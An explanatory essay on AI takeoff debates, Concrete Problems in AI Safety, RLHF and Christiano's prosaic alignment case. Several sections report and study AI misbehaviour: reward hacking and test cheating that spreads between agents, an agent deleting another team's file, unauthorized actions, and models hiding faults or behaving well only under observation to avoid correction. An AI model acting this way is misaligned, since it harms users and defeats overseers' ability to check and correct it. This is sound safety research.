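# Prosaic alignment and the continuity premise in AI lab safety strategies, 2016 to 2022

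## The continuity premise and the sudden-takeoff view it departed from

The continuity premise is the expectation that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world roughly as much as the industrial revolution did, will resemble current systems and arrive by degrees. It has three parts:

- Same methods: developers will build transformative AI with known techniques, chiefly deep learning, at larger scale.
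- Gradual arrival: capability and impact will rise through many intermediate systems, without one large jump.
- Carry-over: safety methods and lessons from weaker systems will still hold for stronger ones.

Between 2016 and 2022, three companies came to base their safety work on this expectation. OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory in San Francisco, with the stated aim of building advanced AI that benefits everyone. DeepMind started in London in 2010, became part of Google in 2014, and by 2016 had a team working on long-term AI safety. Former OpenAI employees, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021 to build large AI models and study how to make them safe.

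A laboratory can reach such an expectation by argument, or adopt it without much argument because it suits people who already train neural networks and want their experiments to matter. Either could have happened at the three companies, and the answer may differ for each part of the premise. The question has some practical importance, because a safety plan that relies on carry-over fails if carry-over is false, even if the other two parts are true.

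### Some machine-learning terms

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. It takes in text, an image or the state of a game as a list of numbers, multiplies and adds these through a series of layers, and produces an output, such as a probability for each possible next word. Deep learning is the use of networks with many layers.

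During training, a program adjusts the network's weights automatically. It repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures the error in the output, called the loss, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. For a language model that predicts the next word, the usual loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the word that actually came next. A probability of one in four gives a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39, and a probability of 1 gives a loss of zero. Developers can average the loss over a large body of text to get a single number to track as models grow. This number measures how well a model predicts text, but does not directly measure which tasks it can do.

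Reinforcement learning trains a system with numerical rewards for its actions instead of correct answers, making the actions that led to high reward more likely. Designers may reward the wrong thing, however. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) use the term "reward hacking" for behavior that earns high reward by exploiting such a mistake. In one of their hypothetical cases, a system rewarded for novel scientific findings learns to fake its data. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them. Much of the concern is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that performs at or above human level across a wide range of real-world tasks.

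### The sudden-takeoff view

Before 2016, the most influential writing on AI risk came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford. Both wrote about takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to far stronger AI. They envisioned a single project crossing some threshold, after which its AI begins to improve itself and the project is soon so far ahead that nobody else can stop it. Bostrom called this lead a decisive strategic advantage.

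Yudkowsky set out his version in late 2008, in a blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson. The debate makes up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Yudkowsky expected a "fast, local increase in capability", which he nicknamed "foom". "Fast" meant weeks or hours, and "local" meant in one system rather than across the whole economy.

His main argument was about feedback. Natural selection produced better and better brains, but the brains did not redesign natural selection. Human brains then produced science and technology, but people have not rewired their own brains with the results. In both cases the process doing the improving stayed more or less fixed while its products got better. An AI that can rewrite its own algorithms removes that separation. Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with a bond. An investor who spends the interest each year accumulates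 returns in a straight line, *y* = *mt*. An investor who puts the interest back into more bonds has returns that grow in proportion to what is already there:

d*y*/d*t* = *my*, with the solution *y* = *e*^(*mt*)

He did not believe that equations like these could describe a real self-improving AI, but his point was that a trend measured before the loop closes is a poor guide to what happens afterwards. He also did not think that self-improvement always runs away. A compiler that optimizes its own code, for example, gets one boost in speed and then stops. But he thought a middle course was implausible, since diminishing returns would have to set in at exactly the right places to give a smooth and gentle rise.

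Self-improvement was only one of his reasons to expect a jump. An AI that was improving slowly on a thousand processors might take over poorly defended computers across the internet and suddenly have vastly more hardware. The human brain is also only about three times as large as that of a typical primate of human size, which he took as a slight hint that a few final changes to a mind can make an enormous difference.

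Bostrom gave the idea a more systematic form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to a chapter summary by Katja Grace (2014), *Superintelligence 6*, he modeled the growth of a system's intelligence as

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

where optimization power is the effort going into improving the system and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. While human researchers supply the effort, a steady effort against steady recalcitrance gives steady growth. Bostrom called the point at which most of the effort comes from the system itself the "crossover". If effort from then on is proportional to intelligence *I*, and recalcitrance stays at a constant *R*, the equation becomes d*I*/d*t* = *cI*/*R* (with *c* a constant), which is exponential growth. If recalcitrance falls as the system improves, growth is faster still. Bostrom concluded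 that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though he did not exclude a slow one.

Grace did not think the argument held. The equation is true by definition, so the argument depends on how near the crossover is, and she saw little reason to put it close to human level. For example, if Google made web search 10% faster and its employees spent 0.5% of their working hours searching, its own work would speed up by 0.05%, far too little to start an explosion. A project has to produce most of its own inputs before this feedback becomes strong. The discussion under her summary includes another objection, to Bostrom's idea that a new human-level AI could leap ahead by quickly reading the whole internet. Such an AI would presumably have read most of the internet already, on its way to becoming human-level. Later language models support this objection, since developers trained them on a large share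 of the public internet well before the models matched people at most work.

Hanson's objections in 2008 were mainly to the word "local". A passage from his book *The Age of Em*, quoted in Muehlhauser's *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (2016), describes the scenario he doubts, in which a small team with a single AI system and tiny resources by global standards finds one big innovation in software architecture and races ahead. His counterexample was Douglas Engelbart, whose group invented the computer mouse and a working hypertext system in the 1960s. Engelbart explicitly planned to build tools that would help his team build better tools. The ideas were excellent, but the team did not become radically productive, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thought this was because useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large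 community of builders and users. He thought minds, like cities, improve gradually because their parts depend on one another so intricately that nobody knows enough to redesign the whole at once.

He also objected to the size of the claim, guessing that an AI would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude, or sixty doublings, to go from unimportant to strong enough to take over the world in a week. Yudkowsky answered that this did not sound right. He had in mind some number of years to reach a critical point, then two to six orders of magnitude to reach molecular nanotechnology, and more after that. Neither man could point to a system that had improved itself in the relevant way, and much of the dispute was about which past events AI would most resemble.

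Yudkowsky ruled out a smooth rise in which programmers' efforts took an AI to the level of a very smart human and then somewhat beyond, with no intelligence explosion. The gradual arrival that the laboratories later relied on is close to this case. He did allow that programmers might bring an AI to average human ability fairly smoothly, though he thought this less likely and said it would count against his view to some degree.

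### What it implied for safety work

If takeoff is sudden, nobody has a chance to learn from mistakes. "You can't count on warning, or time to react," Yudkowsky wrote during the debate. *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), a list of his positions from the same month, adds that a single misstep could be fatal and that testing cannot guarantee that an AI has taken on the intended values. Part of his reason was self-modification. An AI that researchers build with shallow insight changes itself haphazardly at first, and its values may drift. Once it can modify itself reliably, it makes whatever values it then has permanent. He wanted instead an AI whose values came with a guarantee strong enough to hold through a billion successive self-modifications.

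That theoretical program has to be complete before anyone builds the system it applies to, and it gives little reason to study the AI of the day. Ngo and colleagues note that early alignment work mostly framed the problem in terms of symbolic AI, which manipulates explicit facts and rules, or older machine-learning techniques, rather than deep learning.

In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander explains how the choice of safety work depends on the speed of takeoff. If takeoff is sudden, whoever has the first AI to take off controls the outcome, and the safety theory must be worked out beforehand, without experimental trial and error. A gradual takeoff leaves time to test AIs slightly below human level, see how they respond and bring governments on board, but it involves many companies and states, with no one in charge. Alexander concludes that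 people who expect a slow takeoff should worry less about getting every technical detail right beforehand and more about building the capacity to steer policy. Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017) makes the more general point that rapid and gradual gains in capability call for very different approaches.

Besides time, an experimental safety program needs experiments on the right kind of system and results that apply to the next system.

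### How the three parts come apart

Known methods could still produce a jump. Alexander illustrates this with an example from Yudkowsky's side of the argument. The steps from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and from chimpanzees to humans each involved roughly a quadrupling of the number of neurons. The first made little difference to the world, and the second led to language, mathematics and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had about a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2. Developers might repeat that increase every few years and get ordinary improvements each time, until one increase has a far larger effect than the others. The analogy is enough to show that AI built with known methods need not arrive gradually, but it is weak as a forecast, because evolution was not selecting for technology and AI companies select for usefulness.

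Gradual progress could also come from new methods, as Hanson expected. He thought the AI revolution would unfold over decades, like the agricultural and industrial revolutions, but would start with uploads, software copies of individual human brains. If he were right, a laboratory would have plenty of warning, but its safety research on existing methods would be about the wrong kind of machine. Paul Christiano, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, argued in 2016 for working on "prosaic" AGI, built without fundamentally new ideas about intelligence. His argument does not by itself establish how fast AI would progress.

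Carry-over can fail even when the other two parts hold. Suppose developers penalize a model whenever they catch it reward hacking, and each new model is only slightly more capable than the last. Ngo and colleagues argue that at some point a model will know enough about its own training to behave well wherever its supervisors are likely to notice and to exploit errors in the reward elsewhere. The supervisors then see fewer violations but cannot easily tell whether the model has become better behaved or only more careful. A 2001 experiment with digital organisms, small programs that evolve inside a computer, offers a primitive precedent. The organisms evolved to recognize when the experimenters were evaluating them, stopped the unwanted behavior during the evaluation, and resumed it afterwards. Penalizing reward hacking can therefore work up to some level of ability and mislead supervisors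 above it, and models may reach that level without any leap in capability.

### "Continuous" and "slow"

Writers on takeoff often use "gradual", "continuous", "soft" and "slow" interchangeably, but continuous growth, meaning growth without jumps, can still be fast. Yudkowsky's example was a nuclear chain reaction, in which *k* is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies away at *k* = 0.9994 and grows at *k* = 1.0006, although the two values differ by just over a tenth of one percent. The growth is smooth, and output takes about 1,150 generations of neutrons to double. But generations can be so short that this doubling takes a tenth of a second, which would seem sudden to anyone nearby.

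The vocabulary does not help, since the same word covers different spans of time:

| Source | Term | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, as Grace summarizes him | Fast takeoff | Minutes to days |
| | Moderate takeoff | Months or years |
| | Slow takeoff | Decades or centuries |
| Yudkowsky in 2008 | Foom | Weeks or hours, though two years would still support the argument |
| The online forum LessWrong | Soft takeoff | Years or decades |

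A two-year takeoff is therefore moderate by Bostrom's definition, a foom by Yudkowsky's, and soft by the one in LessWrong's *AI Takeoff*. Christiano's 2018 definition instead measures how long world output takes to double, and a takeoff that is slow by his definition would still be faster than any economic change on record.

Yudkowsky treated takeoffs of two years and one week as much the same because everything people regard as fast or slow falls within four orders of magnitude. A two-gigahertz processor performs about 10^15 sequential operations in a week and about 10^19 in a century. Hanson replied that the difference matters a good deal to the people involved, because if the AI became visible one year into a two-year takeoff, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that a project might keep its secret for two years, which would be difficult but hardly unheard of.

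Hanson's point applies equally to safety work that proceeds by experiment. Such work needs enough time between one level of capability and the next to test a system, find what is wrong and fix it, and continuous progress does not guarantee that time. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the research organization Forethought expects AI to speed up change so much that institutions will by default have no time for "slow trial and error".

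## Studying future accidents in present systems: "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., June 2016) proposed a safety research program built on experiments with the machine-learning systems of the day. It described five research problems and suggested first experiments for each, most of which needed only a toy simulation, a video game or a speech recognizer. Three of the six researchers who wrote it, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané, worked at Google Brain, Google's deep-learning group. John Schulman was at OpenAI, Paul Christiano at Berkeley and Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford. Amodei and Christiano soon joined OpenAI, and Amodei and Olah later helped found Anthropic, so the paper's approach reached the labs partly through its authors.

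### The five problems

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" defines an accident as unintended and harmful behavior that emerges from a machine-learning system because its designers chose the wrong objective, were careless about the learning process or made some other error in building it. The definition excludes deliberate misuse. The paper uses a fictional office-cleaning robot as its running example and sorts the robot's possible accidents by where the design went wrong.

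The designers may have written down the wrong objective, in which case even a perfect learner with unlimited data would do harm. If they reward the robot only for cleaning quickly, it may knock over a vase in its path because the objective gives the vase no value, which "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" calls a negative side effect. If they reward it for seeing no messes, it may switch off its own vision or cover the messes with something opaque, which is reward hacking. In a subtler case, the designers reward bleach use because a robot that cleans well usually uses a lot of bleach, but the robot can then pour the bleach down the drain. This is an example of what economists call Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

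Alternatively, the designers may know what they want but find it impractical to check often. The robot should throw away candy wrappers but set aside a stray phone. Asking people whether they have lost anything would settle doubtful cases, but the robot cannot ask every time. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" calls this problem scalable oversight. It mainly proposes a form of reinforcement learning in which the agent sees its reward on only a small share of its attempts, while the designers judge it on all of them. The agent then has to learn easily observed signs of success, such as the absence of visible dirt, and when those signs are reliable. As a first experiment, the paper suggests showing the agent its reward on a random 10% of attempts at a simple task, such as balancing a pole, to see whether it learns almost as fast as it would if it saw every reward.

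Finally, learning may go wrong even when the objective is right. The robot has to experiment with mopping, but it should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet, a problem the paper calls safe exploration. Engineers can write an emergency rule for a robot helicopter that gets too close to the ground, but this works only when the dangers are few and known in advance. The robot may also meet conditions unlike those of its training, which the paper calls distributional shift. Harsh cleaning materials that work on a factory floor can do damage in an office, and a robot that has never seen a pet may try to wash one with soap. Such shifts are dangerous because the system may be just as confident in the new conditions as in the old ones.

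### Why a penalty on side effects is hard to write

The obvious way to protect the vase, without listing every fragile object in the building, is to charge the robot for changing its surroundings. Let *s*₀ be the state of the office at the start, *s*ₜ its state at time *t*, and *d* a measure of the distance between two states. The robot then maximizes

task reward − *λ* · *d*(*s*ₜ, *s*₀)

where *λ* sets how heavily change counts. The trouble is that this formula charges for every change, whoever causes it. If an employee puts a coffee cup on a desk, the office moves away from *s*₀, and the robot can raise its score by taking the cup away. As Amodei and colleagues point out, such an agent would resist other people's actions and even the natural course of events.

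A better version compares the office with what it would have been if the robot had stayed passive:

task reward − *λ* · *d*(*s*ₜ, *n*ₜ)

where *n*ₜ is the predicted state at the same moment under a policy of doing nothing. The coffee cup appears in both states, so it costs nothing. The vase is broken in one and whole in the other, so the robot still pays for it. But "doing nothing" is hard to define. A robot that stops its motors while carrying a heavy box will drop the box. The baseline then includes a smashed box, and the robot pays no penalty for smashing it. The authors suggest comparing against a safe but mediocre policy instead, which helps only if the designers already have one.

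Both versions also depend on how the designers describe a state. A spinning fan changes constantly if the description records the position of each blade, but not if it records only that the fan is on.

Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues identified another fault in the passive baseline in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, also from 2016. Suppose a system builds a house for its operator. Living there would affect the operator's career and the local economy, and none of these effects occur in the baseline. The system can therefore reduce its penalty by building the house and keeping the operator out. They thought a causal model might help by exempting effects that follow from achieving the goal, but this would also exempt the later collapse of a badly built house.

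Another idea in *Concrete Problems* is to penalize the agent's power to cause change. One existing measure, empowerment, is roughly the number of bits of the future that an agent can control through its choice of actions. An agent that can only choose whether to press a button controls at most log₂ 2 = 1 bit, even if the button cuts the electricity to a million homes. An agent under this penalty might also break the vase to lose the option of breaking it later.

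Researchers can find all these faults without a superintelligent robot, which gives some support for working on simple systems. But a remedy that works in simple cases could still fail later. For example, Taylor and colleagues imagined a capable system that responds to an impact penalty by going to great lengths to stop bystanders from noticing it.

### What the paper assumed about later systems

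Public discussion of AI accidents had mostly been about superintelligent agents with badly specified goals. Amodei and colleagues wrote that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents", and that doing so could lead to imprecise speculation. They preferred to discuss practical issues with modern machine learning, and expected the same fundamental challenges to become more important as AI advanced.

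"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" cites three trends to support that expectation. Reinforcement learning, which ties an agent's behavior closely to its environment, was becoming more promising. Agents and environments were becoming more complex, which leaves more things to break. Systems were also gaining autonomy, which would give people fewer chances to step in before harm occurred. Reward hacking in particular should grow, according to the paper, because an agent with more available strategies is more likely to have one that exploits its reward, just as longer programs have more bugs.

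These are arguments that the problems will persist, but carry-over also requires the remedies to keep working, and the paper offers much less support for that. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" says that empirical work on modern systems is likely to be useful against both short-term and long-term risks, and that its ideas against reward hacking "might be scaled up or combined". It does not explain why a remedy that works on a weak agent should work on a strong one. It gives a reason to doubt this for one remedy, the "trip wire", which is a weakness that designers deliberately plant and monitor so that they can stop an agent that exploits it. The paper warns that a sufficiently capable agent might see through the trip wire, avoid it, and do less obvious harm elsewhere.

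"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" says less about the other two parts of the continuity premise. Its examples come from reinforcement learning and supervised learning (training on examples with correct answers), but it notes that other paradigms are possible and that similar issues would probably arise in them. Its argument therefore does not depend on deep learning leading to AGI. The paper also gives no view on the speed of progress. It observes that developers of simple systems can often fix reward hacking through repeated testing without much harm, and that this may become harder with agents that act over longer periods. Its references to capabilities advancing and systems taking on more functions fit a gradual rise most naturally, but it does not argue for one.

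Taylor and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) started from highly capable learners. They too had in mind algorithms broadly like modern machine learning, so the two papers were fairly close on methods, but they differed on what counts as a solution. Taylor and colleagues considered a remedy unsatisfactory in the long term if it depends on the system's ignorance of a fact it could discover, or on its failure to think of some strategy. Some suggestions in *Concrete Problems* fail this test, such as "adversarial blinding", which would keep an agent from understanding how its reward is produced.

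*Concrete Problems* also suggested combining several reward measures, because they are harder to fool in combination than individually. Taylor and colleagues doubted that this would scale. If the goal is to put a sandwich in a room, a clever enough system could deceive the camera, the scale and the human observer all at once. They wanted to define the goal by the state of the room, so that a system that fooled every sensor without delivering the sandwich would still fail, but they did not yet know how. They acknowledged that they mostly surveyed new directions and spent less time on places where researchers could build on existing work. *Concrete Problems* gave researchers more work they could start immediately, but left open whether the results would hold for more capable systems.

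### The first experiments

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (December 2016), by Jack Clark and Amodei, gave the first well-known demonstration. It describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course and none directly for progress. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20% more on average than human players.

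DeepMind (2020) later explained the failure as a problem with shaping rewards, which are extra rewards for steps on the way to a goal. Shaping is safe if it is "potential-based". In the simplest version, the designers assign each position *s* a number *Φ*(*s*) and give the agent a reward of *Φ*(*s*′) − *Φ*(*s*) for moving from *s* to *s*′. These rewards add up to zero over any closed loop, so the agent gains nothing from them by circling. The targets in CoastRunners, however, gave the agent more reward on every lap.

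The boat race showed that reward hacking could arise by accident in an ordinary system. But it was only one game, and the researchers could see the problem by watching the screen. Clark and Amodei suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented it.

The next year researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind tested that idea. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of short video clips of an agent and asked which clip was better. A neural network learned to predict a reward for each moment, on the assumption that

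probability that a person prefers clip *A* to clip *B* = *e*^*R*(*A*) / (*e*^*R*(*A*) + *e*^*R*(*B*))

where *R*(*A*) is the total predicted reward over clip *A*. If the two totals are equal, the probability is one half. If *A* is ahead by 1, it is about 73%. Training adjusts the network so that the choices people actually made become more probable. The agent then learns by ordinary reinforcement learning from the predicted reward, while people compare new clips of its behavior. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

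A simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. It is hard to write a reward for this task by hand. The team used about 700 comparisons for each task in a set of simulated robot tasks and 5,500 for each Atari game. People judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, so this was also a result on scalable oversight.

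The method moved the weak point from the formula to the human judge. In another task, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers could tell what had gone wrong, so they were able to fix it by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. Later proposals such as iterated amplification address tasks that people cannot judge so easily. RLHF did carry over to much larger systems. OpenAI used the same basic method in 2022 to train InstructGPT, a language model that follows instructions. This is some of the most direct evidence of carry-over from the period, but it concerns the training method and gives little indication of how long human judgment remains a sufficient check.

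### Reward hacking in current agents

Ten years later, the systems that hack their rewards are mostly agents built on language models, which *Concrete Problems* barely mentions. The problems it describes still apply to these agents well enough that Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, could rewrite classic reinforcement-learning safety tasks as text for them.

The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Across 25 scenarios and 20 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) also reports rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These estimates are rough; for example, the interval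 for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

In one of Gray Swan's cases, which resembles the vase example, an agent told to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. Such side effects also occur outside tests. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents, and an automatic classifier labeled 17.2% of them as destructive actions and 6.0% as reward hacking. Nobody has verified the reports, and people are more likely to post about a deleted file than about a subtle cheat they may never notice.

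The 2016 account of why agents cheat fits language models less well. It holds that an agent treats an exploit like any other strategy because the reward is its only guide, but language models have usually learned a good deal about what people want. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that cheated on evaluation tasks although they showed awareness that users would not want this, and disavowed cheating when asked. Other evidence is more mixed. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested 13 leading models on tasks with tempting shortcuts. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), Thaman found that 72% of the cheating episodes included an explicit rationale, which suggests that models often treat an exploit as legitimate problem-solving. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that five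 models in cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute called their own cheating wrong less than half the time. Either way, knowing what its designers intended has not been enough to keep an agent from reward hacking.

How an agent behaves alone also does not predict how it behaves in a group. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that they could pass only by breaking an explicit rule. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When a shared record showed that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too. Rejecting cheats only partly prevented this. After an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents that saw one still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the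 others.

The models' weights were the same in every condition, so their capability had not changed, but what they had learned in one setting did not carry over to another. Distributional shift is the closest of the 2016 problems, but the paper did not consider bad behavior that spreads between systems. Vaid's result is also limited because the experimenters planted the first cheat in most experiments and all the tasks were of one kind. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

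The case for measuring everyday cheating is itself a carry-over argument, which holds that cheating when little is at stake is a sign of worse behavior when the stakes are higher. Cawley (2026) quotes this argument in the headline of *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) provide some experimental support in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model knowledge of reward-hacking strategies and trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's production training. Learning to hack those tasks could make the model seriously misaligned in other ways. Because the researchers supplied the knowledge, the experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often it would happen unaided.

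Taylor and colleagues warned that smarter systems would be better at finding loopholes. In Gray Swan's results, cheating does not simply rise with capability, since some of the strongest models cheat least. Claude Opus 5.5 also cheats less than Claude Opus 5, whose rate Faisal puts at 14.1%. Developers can evidently reduce the behavior that such tests measure. In a different kind of test, however, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that the model took unauthorized actions more often than earlier OpenAI models.

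### A model that behaves well because it is in training

A low score is also hard to interpret because, as Ngo and colleagues argue, a model may behave well only where its supervisors are likely to notice. The five problems omit this possibility, though the remark about agents that recognize trip wires comes nearest to it. Taylor and colleagues directly described the motive for such behavior. Programmers who discover that a system has the wrong objective will want to repair it. A learner that can predict this has an incentive to hide the fault, because its present objective is unlikely to be achieved once they replace it.

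A better measure of the cleaning robot's work would stop it from covering up messes, but would not expose a learner of this kind. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data and models can't learn the answers beforehand, but a model may still be able to recognize a test.

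## Christiano's case for aligning AI built with known methods, 2016

On November 19, 2016, Paul Christiano published a blog post called "Prosaic AI alignment". *Concrete Problems*, which he had co-written earlier that year, left open whether the machine learning of the day would lead to AGI. In the post, he supposed that it would and argued that this case should probably be the largest focus of alignment research. Christiano joined OpenAI only after finishing his PhD in 2017 and eventually ran its language-model alignment team (Filan, 2021), so he did not write the post to defend a company's plans.

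### What "prosaic" means

Christiano used "prosaic AGI" to mean AI that can replicate human behavior but was built without fundamentally new ideas about how intelligence works. Its developers would combine known learning algorithms with more computing power, data and a lot of engineering. He thought researchers in 2016 could already write code that might produce superhuman reinforcement learning, given enough computing power and adjustment, but nobody could write code for a system that pursued its users' values. There were proposals for building such a system, but researchers needed more good ideas even to know which experiments to run.

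Christiano saw little reason to expect this gap to close as developers build stronger systems. Building prosaic AGI would show that no new ideas were needed, which would itself be surprising. It would also show which approach worked and provide some experimental data. But alignment proposals were not stuck for lack of this kind of information. He thought having the finished AI might make researchers several times more efficient, but would not give them an idea of how to proceed if they had none. By definition, the work would also reveal no deep surprises about intelligence that might help them.

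This premise fits poorly with the labs' later practice of iterative deployment, in which they release successively stronger systems and learn from each how to make the next one safe. If Christiano was right, researchers can learn the most important lessons without having the stronger system. The history of RLHF gives him some support, since he and his colleagues worked out the method on simulated robots and Atari games years before anyone had a capable chatbot. But OpenAI had to train large language models to find out how well the method worked on them.

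### An organization that maximizes profit

Christiano illustrated the danger with an organization run by software that developers train by reinforcement learning to maximize profit. If the learner were powerful enough, the organization could outcompete human companies at making and selling cheap goods, but it could also make money by influencing government policy or by manipulating and extorting people. The shareholders benefit as long as they control its hardware and reward signal, and the public is reasonably safe as long as the law can restrain it. Neither condition holds once such organizations are stronger than their owners and the police. Developers can reward profit because it is easy to calculate, but they have no comparable way to reward acting in the shareholders' real interests.

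A reader later objected that reward is a signal that changes how a trained agent thinks, not what the agent aims at, so a well-chosen series of rewards might produce an agent that does what people wish. Christiano agreed that an agent with high reward need not be trying to get it. But he claimed that nobody knew how to choose rewards that would reliably have the desired effect, and that claim does not depend on what the agent aims at.

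People could respond by keeping such systems weak or under close control. Christiano thought this would probably work, but with a significant risk of trouble, because anyone who loosened the restrictions would gain an economic advantage. If the systems were very powerful, a few defectors might quickly overtake an honest majority. An alignment method therefore has to add so little burden that careful developers can keep up with careless ones.

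### Three reasons for priority

Christiano's first reason was that the work could start immediately. An obvious objection is that researchers in 2016 did not know which network design or training method would lead to AGI. He answered with an upper bound on the cost of this ignorance. Take the worst case, in which each possible design needs a completely different approach to alignment, and suppose that researchers work on the likeliest design, which has probability *p*. An hour of their work then has a chance *p* of being useful. If they had known the right design in advance, it would have been useful for certain, so

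speedup from knowing the details ≤ 1/*p*

If three candidate designs had probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, for example, knowing which one would be built would at most double the expected value of an hour's work. Christiano thought the details most likely to matter were large architectural choices, and that there were few of these.

Another reader asked whether the bound should use the least likely design. If a field divides its effort in proportion to the probabilities and the design given a 20% chance turns out to be right, knowing this earlier would have multiplied the useful work by five. Christiano replied that he meant the expected value of the first unit of effort, and that unlucky researchers could do far worse. The bound also leaves out whatever people would learn from experiments on the finished system, for which he had only a guess of "several times".

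His second reason was that the problem was important, since he put the chance of prosaic AGI above 10%. Learning algorithms with a lot of data and computing power had done surprisingly well over the previous 30 years compared with methods that require an understanding of how to think. He guessed that someone in 1990, forced to describe a concrete way that AGI might work, could easily have put 10–20% on the same cluster of possibilities. He also expected any other kind of AGI to use many of the same techniques, so some of the work would remain useful even if AGI required new ideas.

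The argument was stronger because Christiano thought that, if prosaic AGI was possible, there was a significant chance of broadly human-level AI within 10 to 20 years. He guessed that an hour of alignment work was perhaps ten times as important if AI came within 15 years as if it came later, because of diminishing returns. For instance, if the benefit of research grows with the logarithm of the total hours *H*, one more hour adds about 1/*H*. The factor of ten would then hold if the field did ten times as much total work by the later date as by the earlier one.

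*Illustration, with invented probabilities.* Suppose there is a 20% chance that AGI is prosaic and comes within 15 years, and an 80% chance that it comes later by other methods. The expected value of an hour's work on each case is

prosaic and early: 0.2 × 10 = 2

other and late: 0.8 × 1 = 0.8

The less likely case accounts for 2/2.8, or about 71%, of the total. The two cases would contribute equally to the total if the early one had a probability of 1/11, or about 9%.

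This simple version exaggerates, because the factor of ten belongs to early arrival and not to known methods. AGI could also come early through a new idea, or late through known methods. The following invented figures keep the 20% chance of early arrival but allow for all four combinations:

| Case | Probability | Value of an hour | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, known methods | 0.10 | 10 | 1.00 |
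| Early, new ideas | 0.10 | 10 | 1.00 |
| Late, known methods | 0.08 | 1 | 0.08 |
| Late, new ideas | 0.72 | 1 | 0.72 |

Known methods now account for 18% of the probability and about 39% of the value. They would account for about 67% of the value if 90% of the early cases used them, rather than half. The argument depends a good deal on how strongly early arrival correlates with the use of known methods. Christiano thought prosaic AGI was much more probable if AI came soon, which is plausible because there would be less time for anyone to have a new idea.

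Christiano's third reason was that the problem might be solvable. He mostly argued against people who were confident that it was unsolvable, and did not claim to know that it could be solved.

Christiano's argument does not require prosaic AGI to be likely, and he did not say that it was. It does not require AGI to arrive gradually either, and he was not relying on a series of weaker systems to reveal the problems in time. He said that surprisingly rapid progress would make the situation riskier, as would political tension, fragmented development and a large "hardware overhang", a stock of computers that new AI software could immediately use. He hoped first to find a plausible method that would work for at least one version of the unknown details, and only then to ask how much it depended on them.

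### MIRI's objection

The opposing view that Christiano took most seriously came from MIRI. Some of its researchers thought that aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible, and that anyone who built AGI before understanding intelligence much more deeply would be in serious trouble.

The two sides disagreed less about which methods would produce AGI first. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, said the easiest and fastest route to AGI was probably a "massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". He compared safe AI to autopilot software, whose engineers choose a different architecture from the start because they need guarantees about its behavior.

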